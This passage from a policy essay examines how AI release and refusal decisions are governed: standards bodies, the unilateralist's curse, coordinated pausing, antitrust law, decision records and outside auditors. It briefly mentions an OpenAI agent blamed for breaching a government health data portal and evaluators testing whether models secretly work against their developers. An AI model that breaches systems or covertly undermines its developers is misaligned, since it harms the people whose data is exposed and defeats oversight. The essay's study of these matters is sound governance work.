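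| Comparative benefit | High: common standards that work across borders | Low until the standards are ready | Disputed: includes the main military powers but has agreed no limits |
| Integrity | High: it consulted its participants before deciding | Mixed: it promises balanced participation, which critics say is missing | Mixed: it follows its rules but has made little progress towards its goals |
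| Transparency that allows contestation | High: open debate and published reasons | Low: the public can't see which employers the experts have | Mixed: many positions are public, but a state needn't justify an objection |

The IETF does well even though no government authorised its decision. Consent matters less for a body whose standards people are free to ignore.

The democratic states in the weapons talks consented to the convention and its consensus rule, which gives them a reason to respect what its members decide together. But when Russia blocks a treaty, it prevents the members from reaching a decision. They haven't decided that autonomous weapons are acceptable, and the convention's legitimacy doesn't make Russia's reasons any better.

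The EU process is weakest on transparency. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission which organisations the experts on JTC 21 work for. The Commission answered that it held no documents with that information. This matters more because the experts don't settle only technical questions. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that they also have to make broader choices about how to protect fundamental rights. One such choice is how much more often a hiring program may wrongly reject women than men.

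EU courts have been moving towards more openness. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing some that the Commission had refused to release (Euronews, 2024). On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

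### Do industry and rich states dominate?

Corporate Europe Observatory also claimed in its complaint to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. This is plausible because a company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while a patients' group may struggle to send anyone. The EU funds some consumer groups and trade unions to take part, but national standards bodies cast the votes.

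Removing the companies would be a mistake, because a committee without people who build AI systems could easily write tests that nobody can run. Publishing who employs each expert and paying for more people without a commercial interest to take part would help more. Outsiders can also look at who gains from each refusal. The public has good reason to be suspicious if engineers from AI companies decline to require an expensive safety test, but less if they decline to approve a profitable use of their own products.

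Rich states dominate in a different way. The consensus rule formally gives Malawi the same power to block a weapons treaty as the United States. But a poor country that objects alone may worry about losing aid or trade, and it can't stop a powerful country from building the weapons anyway. The 163 votes in the General Assembly showed broad agreement, but they didn't oblige the five opponents to give up anything.

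The US–China dialogue gives other countries no formal say. VOA notes that Australia blamed an OpenAI agent for a breach of a government health data portal, yet Australia isn't part of the planned incident channel. Two governments whose companies build most of the strongest models can reasonably start by themselves, and a warning system for two countries is better than none. But if they later agree on which models are too dangerous to release, other countries will have to live with a decision they had no part in, and will have little reason to accept it unless they can see the evidence and respond to it.

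## When several parties must agree

Russia could hold up the weapons talks by itself because every member had to agree. AI developers are in the opposite position, since any one of them can release a capability that all the others have decided to withhold. In both cases, one party can decide for everyone, which makes certain mistakes much more likely.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a rich landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, expecting them to do little harm. They became the country's most hated pests. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference once Austin did. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. If each of several people can act alone,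 and each acts only when she thinks it would be good for everyone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of acting. Even if nobody is selfish, the more people who can act, the likelier it is that at least one will badly overestimate the benefits.

When any one member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides whether it happens. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the problem that arises when any one member can act alone, and give the vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

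Suppose five companies have each built the medical model, and each judges separately whether releasing it would do more good than harm. Each is wrong 10% of the time. If the model is harmful, the chance that all five recognise this is 0.9⁵, or 59%. So if any one company may release it, a harmful model will be released about 41% of the time. If any one company may block it, a beneficial model will be blocked equally often. Under majority rule, a wrong decision requires at least three of the five to be wrong, which happens about 0.9% of the time.

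| Rule for releasing the model | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one company may release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The best rule depends on how bad the harm would be compared with the benefit. Suppose a model is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial before anyone has examined it. A company approves a beneficial model nine times as often as a harmful one, so each approval multiplies the odds that the model is beneficial by nine, and each objection divides them by nine. Four approvals and one objection leave odds of 729 to 1, so letting the lone objector win makes sense only if the harm would be more than 729 times as great as the benefit. With three approvals and two objections, the odds are 9 to 1,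 so a simple majority is enough unless the harm would be more than nine times the benefit. On these numbers, the risk of exposing hospital records probably wouldn't justify giving every company a veto, but the risk of helping someone start a pandemic might.

The 10% error rate is only an illustration. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, a judge's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, so people rarely misjudge something clearly terrible. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each judge is wrong about 16% of the time, and at least one of five goes ahead about 58% of the time. At two standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to about 11%. The curse therefore mostly leads to the release of things whose harm is small compared with the uncertainty about it. This is not very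 reassuring for a new AI capability, because the uncertainty may be huge.

### Shared evidence and shared incentives

The figures in the table also depend on the companies making their mistakes independently. Suppose all five rely partly on the same public test, which gives all five the wrong answer 5% of the time, and each company also errs by itself just often enough to keep its overall error rate at 10%. A majority vote now goes wrong about 5% of the time instead of 0.9%, because voting can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. The curse also weakens: if any one company may release the model, a harmful one gets out about 28% of the time instead of 41%. If the companies had no evidence except the shared test, every rule in the table would fail 10% of the time.

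Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people first share their data and reasoning. This should help if the five companies have run different tests, but if they have all read the same test report, together they have little more information than one company has alone.

Incentives are a bigger problem, since the model assumes that everyone is trying to do what is best for all. AI companies earn money from releases, so they are likely to err toward releasing. If commercial pressure led each of five companies to approve 60% of harmful AI models, a majority vote would approve 68% of them, which is worse than letting one company decide. Requiring all five to agree would cut this to 8%. But a company that has fallen behind would then have an incentive to use its veto to hold up the leader.

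Adding voters who don't profit from releases would therefore do more good than adding a sixth company. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone affected, or to everyone competent to judge. They also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have developed the ability but stopped because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among the companies with the most powerful models would have this bias.

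A company can also correct for the curse without consulting anyone. It should ask what it would mean if it were the only one in favour, and require a larger expected benefit when more others could act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, two possible actors should each go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds about half a standard deviation. With four possible actors, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.

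### What one refusal achieves

If a rival can release an equivalent, a refusal only delays the capability's deployment, as in Commey's model. The length of the delay depends on how far behind the rivals are.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The 2026 International AI Safety Report repeated this estimate. It dates from 2025 and the gap has been narrowing, so six months is the safer figure to use now. It also averages across many abilities, and the lag for a particular one, such as identifying patients, could be quite different.

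Suppose releasing the medical model would do $10 million of harm a month, mostly through blackmail, and $12 million of good, mostly by finding patients with faulty implants. Its developer refuses, and six months later a rival releases an open-weight equivalent. The refusal has avoided $60 million of harm and lost $72 million of benefit, leaving people $12 million worse off. But suppose hospitals used the six months to strip identifying details from their records, and this prevented a fifth of the harm in the year after the rival's release. That would prevent another $24 million of harm, so the refusal would leave people $12 million better off. If the rival took twelve months instead, the refusal would avoid $120 million of harm and lose $144 million of benefit, and the same precautions would exactly offset the $24 million loss.

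More generally, the gain from refusing is

L(h − b) + r × h × T,

where L is the delay in months, h and b are the monthly harm and benefit, r is the share of later harm that the extra preparation prevents, and T is the number of months for which it does so. If h is larger than b, waiting is worthwhile even if nobody prepares. If b is larger, the refusal is justified only by what people do with the time. Precautions that hospitals would have taken just as quickly after an immediate release don't count towards r.

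Preparation is probably worth most in cybersecurity because, as Zhang notes, an attacker needs only one flaw, whereas a defender has to guard against all of them. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* that there is a "narrow window" in which the best available models can make critical systems much more secure. He also gives this as the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly. Limited access, as in Project Glasswing, uses this window and recovers part of the lost benefit.

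The delay ends sooner if another closed developer catches up first. OpenAI's reportedly similar GPT-5.6 went into limited preview 80 days after Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. If the leading US companies had agreed to hold back, the delay might have lasted until an open-weight or foreign developer caught up, which Epoch estimates would take at least six months. A joint refusal can offer those extra months, but an open-weight release would end the delay permanently.

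### Proposals to refuse together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk starting one alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would rather all of them slowed down than none, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. Unlike in the unilateralist's curse, where companies honestly disagree about the danger, here they could agree completely about it and still race. Several proposals try to solve this by making each company's restraint depend on the others'.

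The most detailed of these proposals is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would learn of the failure and do the same. Everyone would then wait while the developer or an auditor investigated the failure and added safeguards, and would resume only after meeting a safety threshold.

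The scheme could be voluntary, rest on a contract between developers, give one auditor authority over all of them, or become a legal requirement. Alaga and Schuett think a single auditor best balances effectiveness with what companies might accept, though they eventually want a legal requirement. A contract's weakness is that a company could break it and pay the penalty if the model it was holding back was worth more.

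One failed test would stop everyone, so the scheme resembles the rule that lets any one company block a release. If five developers each test a harmless model, and each test gives a false alarm 10% of the time, the chance of a needless pause is again 41%. Alaga and Schuett would set the danger threshold very high, which reduces false alarms but makes a real danger easier to miss. A quick second test by someone else would probably help more, because it could end a mistaken pause within days. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leading developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors.

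The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 asked for much less. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter's signatories at launch were all employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter sought the ability to slow down later and didn't commit its signatories to anything. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it didn't call for a stop or even a pause.

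In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* went further and proposed three steps. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to the legal issues, companies would first give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model able to break into software by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could train it further or release it. The companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step would bring in governments that aren't democratic, with inspections to check compliance.

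Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. On 22 November he proposed a more specific limit, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed figure until they could monitor and understand their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it would start, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

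Perplexity is useful here because developers can measure it without first agreeing on what is dangerous, though they would still have to use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens. But perplexity doesn't measure danger directly. A developer could keep a model's perplexity above the limit and then train it further to break into computers, so detecting dangerous capabilities would depend heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

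| Proposal | What it would commit signatories to | How others would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing, voluntary | Nothing binding | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Coordinated pausing, by contract | Pause when any member's model fails | Penalties for breaking the contract |
| Coordinated pausing, with one auditor | Pause when the auditor reports a failure, and resume only with its permission | The auditor |
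| Coordinated pausing, by law | The same tests and pauses for every frontier developer | A regulator with the power to fine |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing | Nobody |
| Amodei's essay | Admit evaluators; later, meet agreed conditions at each checkpoint | Evaluators, then governments and inspectors |
| Pachocki's common limits | Stay within a limit until the industry meets a safety milestone | Not yet decided |

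Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman endorsed the common limits and suggested they could further the aims of the White House accord on AI. That accord is voluntary, so a limit agreed under it would still depend on the companies keeping their promises.

### The obstacle in competition law

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them on 18 September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* explains that they object to rivals slowing down together, which they say gives subscribers fewer improvements for the same price, but not to a company slowing down by itself. They point to the executives who publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours. This seems weak evidence of a deal, since executives can agree that a slowdown is desirable without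 settling how much each company will slow down. A signed commitment to Pachocki's limits would give the plaintiffs a much better case.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including those in which competitors simply fix prices or cut output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a cut in output, in which case a good safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal.

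A safety justification may fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. The Court said that such an argument should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry, and that judges may consider only an agreement's effects on competition.

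Competition lawyers disagree about how far antitrust law limits agreements to slow AI development. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report, cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He also thinks they fall under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, thinks the companies put themselves in a bad position by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect.

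Bergmayer's advice is sound, but it works only if the delay really is a side effect. If companies share a new test that takes six weeks to run, each release may come six weeks later without anyone agreeing to a delay. It would be hard to call the delay a side effect if companies agreed to stay below a certain perplexity until 2028.

EU law is more open to safety justifications. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) allows them if they meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable, and the companies must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

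The European Commission applied these conditions in 1999, when it let washing machine manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as the savings on consumers' electricity bills. A short, joint delay to a model that failed an agreed hacking test might qualify for similar reasons, because the subscribers who had to wait would be among those protected from attacks. An open-ended cap on every new model would be harder to justify as indispensable.

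Clubic also describes a contrasting case, in which the Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars. They had legitimately worked together on technology to reduce emissions, but then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies could make the same mistake if they agreed not only to meet a common safety standard but also not to exceed it.

### Lawful ways to coordinate

Competition law allows a company to pause alone, as Anthropic did in November. Companies can also exchange some technical information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the US antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems if the sharing was properly designed. Developers could reasonably expect similar treatment if they warned each other about a way around a safeguard. The statement doesn't cover discussions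 of when to release a model or how quickly to improve it.

An auditor could pass on warnings so that the companies needn't talk to each other. Alaga and Schuett expect that separate agreements with an independent body would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they aren't experts in this law. This may be too optimistic, because US courts can infer a conspiracy among competitors that deal only with a common intermediary, if each agrees to a restriction on the understanding that the others will too. Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on this understanding. An auditor that only reports test results, and leaves each company to decide what to do, would be safer legally but less likely to produce a joint pause.

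Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion, saying whether the agency would object to a particular plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Most of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted this kind of guidance. Such guidance can't fully protect the companies because subscribers and state governments could still sue.

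Government authorisation can provide stronger protection, but informal approval isn't enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies gained no immunity even if officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it, because immunity had to be granted in the way Congress had laid down. The White House accord would therefore not protect its signatories if they used it to agree on a slowdown.

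The Defense Production Act, which officials threatened to use against Anthropic, offers one possible route to such an agreement. The act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act would cover an agreement to make something more slowly.

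A new exemption would be clearer, and the companies want one. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei as requesting a waiver to discuss joint limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

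The critics are right that companies have often used safety as a pretext for cartels, and that the firms asking for this exemption would benefit from a less expensive race. But the effect on newcomers depends on what the companies agree to. A cap on the most powerful models would give smaller developers time to catch up, while costly safety checks for every developer, including those far behind, would do much more to protect the leaders. An exemption could allow agreements on caps but not on such checks, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year unless Congress renewed it.

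A law requiring every developer to stop at the same limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. US law generally lets competitors campaign together for such a law, so the signatories of the July letter took little legal risk. Passing a law would take longer than signing an agreement, but it would also bind a US developer that refused to sign.

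## The record a refusal should leave

If five companies stop selling a capability in the same month, a court may suspect a cartel, and customers may suspect a sales tactic. A company that acted alone and for good reasons can answer both suspicions most easily with a record it wrote at the time. The same record would help a hospital understand why it wasn't among the chosen twenty, and help a new chief executive decide whether the old reasons still hold.

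### Tracing a decision and answering for it

In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll says traceability requires that people be able to find out what a computing system did, and also how and for what purpose its makers built it, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) lists some of Kroll's conditions and tools, including a transparent design process, reproducible results, and structured logs.

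The same idea applies to refusals. A hospital that the medical company turned away should be able to trace the rejection letter back to the list of twenty, the person who approved the list, the threshold in the company's policy and the test that the model failed. Someone should also be able to rerun that test.

A refusal can be fully traceable and still be a mistake. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a software engineering standard that defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between things such as requirements and tests. The paper objects that the usual records don't establish whether the relationship is a good one. For example, the company could link its refusal to a report in which the model identified only one patient in fifty. The evidence wouldn't support the decision even though the trail was complete, and only a person who reads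 the report and is free to disagree would notice.

The political scientist Mark Bovens described accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a board or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues rely on this distinction between giving an account and facing consequences. If the company's full explanation of why it left out the twenty-first hospital reveals a clerical error, but the hospital stays off the list, the company has given an account that had no consequences.

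### The decision record in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to record each consequential decision in five stages:

1. who supplied the evidence;
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
3. who decided;
4. whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision;
5. what happened afterwards.

The public summary would state who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. Only an outside supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without risking her career. An executive who overrode a warning would have no such protection.

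The paper also sets a standard for companies that claim to have their AI under control. They must name the person responsible for the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and supply a number that others can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They must also show that someone has exercised the power to stop, or tested it under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. This last requirement is particularly useful because a company can easily describe a power it has never used. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of them, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

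The supervisor in this scheme would be independently funded but work inside the company with an employee's access, and could halt very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents about to operate outside a test environment. Setting up this role would require a contract, and eventually a law, but any company could start publishing the records on its own.

The paper also proposes that companies publish two durations for each new generation of models: the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the time an independent team takes to complete a review whose contents it fixed in advance. If checking takes longer than building, a backlog can form, which the paper calls review debt. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and its only review team needs six months for each. The first model waits six months for its review to end,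 the second eight and the third ten. In general, if building takes b months and checking takes c months, with c > b, model n waits c + (n − 1)(c − b) months.

The length of a review doesn't show its quality, so the paper doesn't treat any ratio of the two clocks as a danger threshold. It recommends that each company state beforehand which checks it must finish before taking the next step. If a company with such a rule withholds a model because those checks are unfinished, outsiders can verify that reason without learning anything dangerous. But a company that wants to keep a model for its own use could prolong the review. The paper recommends that the supervisor keep both clocks because the company can manipulate them. A refusal gives the company a second motive to do so.

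### What the fifty older mechanisms support

Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty mechanisms by which societies have let someone say no or check a decision, to show that the idea is an old one. The mechanisms range from the football referee to a Talmudic rule that freed the accused if the guilty verdict was unanimous. The researchers coded each one by the question or measure it illustrates. For example, the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the factory illustrates the question of who inside an organisation can say no.

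They conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Readers can't check this from the table, because the codes don't cover how the mechanisms began. Some entries look like exceptions. The 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites needed both countries, and the international rules on bank capital came out of long negotiations.

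The authors chose examples that fit their principles, and they say the examples aren't evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. A test of the proposal would have some companies keep the record and others not, then compare their decisions. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of review.

### Adapting the record to refusals

The five stages suit a decision to release a model, because release soon produces evidence about whether it was wise. A refusal produces much less. If the company only waits to see what happens, the fifth stage may stay empty for years, and that will look like success. The company should write down at the start who will go without the model, what it expects them to lose, and when it expects a rival to offer a substitute, so that others can later compare these forecasts with what happened.

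The power to stop deployment also needs a counterpart, the power to lift a refusal. A refusal already stops deployment, so the important questions are who can lift it and whether anyone ever has. Rosenbacke and colleagues give their supervisor only powers to halt something, none of which would help a hospital that the company had wrongly excluded.

Safety staff often object when a company releases a model, while those who object to withholding one may be sales staff who lose commission or a doctor who knows patients the model could have helped. The company should record what both it and the objectors stand to gain, but it should answer the objectors' arguments whatever their interests.

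Finally, a refusal needs an end date because nothing else forces people to reconsider it, whereas an accident will usually make them reconsider a release. The effect of that date should depend on the kind of refusal. A government ban on other people's products should lapse unless an official renews it and gives reasons. A company's decision to withhold its own model should stay in force after the date, because a missed deadline should not cause a release, especially an open-weight one, which would be permanent. The company should still have to sign a new decision by the date, and an outside auditor should say so publicly if it is late.

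A full record makes sense when a company withholds a capability from the general public, or when a government forbids it to others. A line in a log is enough when a salesman turns away a customer, and a small hospital that declines to adopt a model can explain its decision in a paragraph.

### An example on one page

Here is how the medical company might record its decision to offer the model to only twenty hospitals. All the details are invented.

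| Entry | Public summary |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Refusal 14, signed on 2 March, before the company answered any hospital |
| What the company refused | General sale of the model, because it can't switch off the model's ability to identify patients from records without names |
| To whom | Everyone except twenty hospitals |
| Rule | Section 4 of the safety policy: no general sale if the model identifies more than one patient in ten |
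| Evidence | The model identified 2,000 patients from 5,000 records, and 1,100 with the best available filter. The testers report to the safety director |
| Expected cost | About 300 patients with faulty implants attend hospitals without access |
| Substitutes | None today; the company expects a rival product within nine months |
| Objections before signing | One employee said those patients would go untraced; another, who earns commission, said a rival would take the market. In reply to the first, the company will run urgent implant searches for any hospital that asks |
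| Decision owner | Maria Lindqvist, chief executive. She or the board can lift the refusal; they have lifted 2 of the previous 13 |
| The company's interest | The twenty hospitals pay a fee, and four were already customers |
| Who keeps access | The twenty hospitals, listed with the selection criteria, and 35 employees, for safety tests only |
| What would reverse it | An outside tester finds that a filter brings the rate below one in ten. If a rival releases an equivalent, the company will reconsider within 14 days |
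| Expiry | 1 September, unless the owner signs a renewal based on new evidence |
| Where to object | The company's access panel |
| What the public can't see | How the model identifies patients, until hospitals can protect their records, and the objectors' names. An outside auditor has both |

A patients' group could dispute the figure of 300, a rejected hospital could compare itself with the criteria, and anyone could check in December whether a rival product had appeared.

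Officials and companies left several of these entries blank in 2026. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 left out the evidence, the condition for lifting the order and the end date. OpenAI never told outsiders what test result it would have needed to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Auditors

A company could fill in every entry in the record and still mislead its readers. It could make a model look dangerous by testing it without its filter, or choose hospitals for their budgets and write the selection criteria afterwards. Someone outside the company has to compare the record with the test data, the access logs and what the people involved remember.

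*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving this work to professional auditors, as companies already do with their accounts. The auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information, including records of how it makes decisions and interviews with staff. They would give full reports to the board and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a redacted version. An audit's conclusions would expire once their assumptions stopped being true, which is a sensible rule for refusals too.

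The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper calls for the leading developers to reach the second soon. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An auditor today could therefore rerun the test on the 5,000 records and check the list of hospitals, but couldn't guarantee that the company had hidden nothing.

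An auditor's independence depends heavily on money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that audits the auditors.

### Are the embedded evaluators in place?

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman then did the same. By late November, their companies had only partly kept these promises.

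Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it would have more to lose from a harsh report on Anthropic than a nonprofit with its own funding.

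Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies also wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication.

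On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. Their tasks and limits differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they may question |
| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
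| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has an employee's access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who points out that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

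The terms do contain some protections. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know where to be suspicious.

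The larger gap is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, an omission thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessments therefore won't establish why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A second Transluce assessment, which both organisations intend for early 2027, would come closest, because OpenAI would explain how test results influence its release decisions.

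Outsiders with better access would still have too much material to review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. A one-page record would help in practice, because an outsider with six days could use it to decide which tests and people to start with.

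### Employees who report a false record

If the medical company's testers know that the filter works much better than the record suggests, an auditor may never find out unless one of them speaks up. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right about that, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

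California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who deal with serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. This protection doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators.

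The Act also gives less protection to people who report unjustified refusals. It covers a tester who reports that a model is too dangerous to release, but usually not one who reports that her employer exaggerated a danger to favour its best customers, because an unnecessary refusal isn't a catastrophe and is usually legal. The second tester might have a claim if the company had publicly misstated a catastrophic risk, which the Act forbids. It would be simple to extend the protection to anyone who tells an approved auditor that a decision record is false, whether the decision was to deploy or to refuse.

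### Records written afterwards

People who have to justify a decision after making it tend to find good reasons for it. The Department of War's memo against Anthropic was a late justification of this kind, since it came after the public announcements. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a subtler version, in which a company logs a real objection only after the decision, so that the objector appears to have had a chance to change the outcome.

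*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends append-only logs, in which people can add entries but not alter or delete old ones. A company that runs its own log could still replace the whole log. To rule that out, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each record on the day it signs the record. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. Changing even one comma in the text produces a completely different string, and if the company adds some random characters to the record before hashing it, nobody can work out the contents from the hash. An auditor can later recalculate the hash from the record and compare it with the published one.

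Publishing a hash of the record proves that the text existed on that date, but not that it was true. A dishonest company could also write two records, one citing safety and one citing a shortage of computing power, publish both hashes, and later reveal whichever record suited it. Numbering the records and giving the auditor all of them on the day the hashes are published would prevent this.

### Blaming one person

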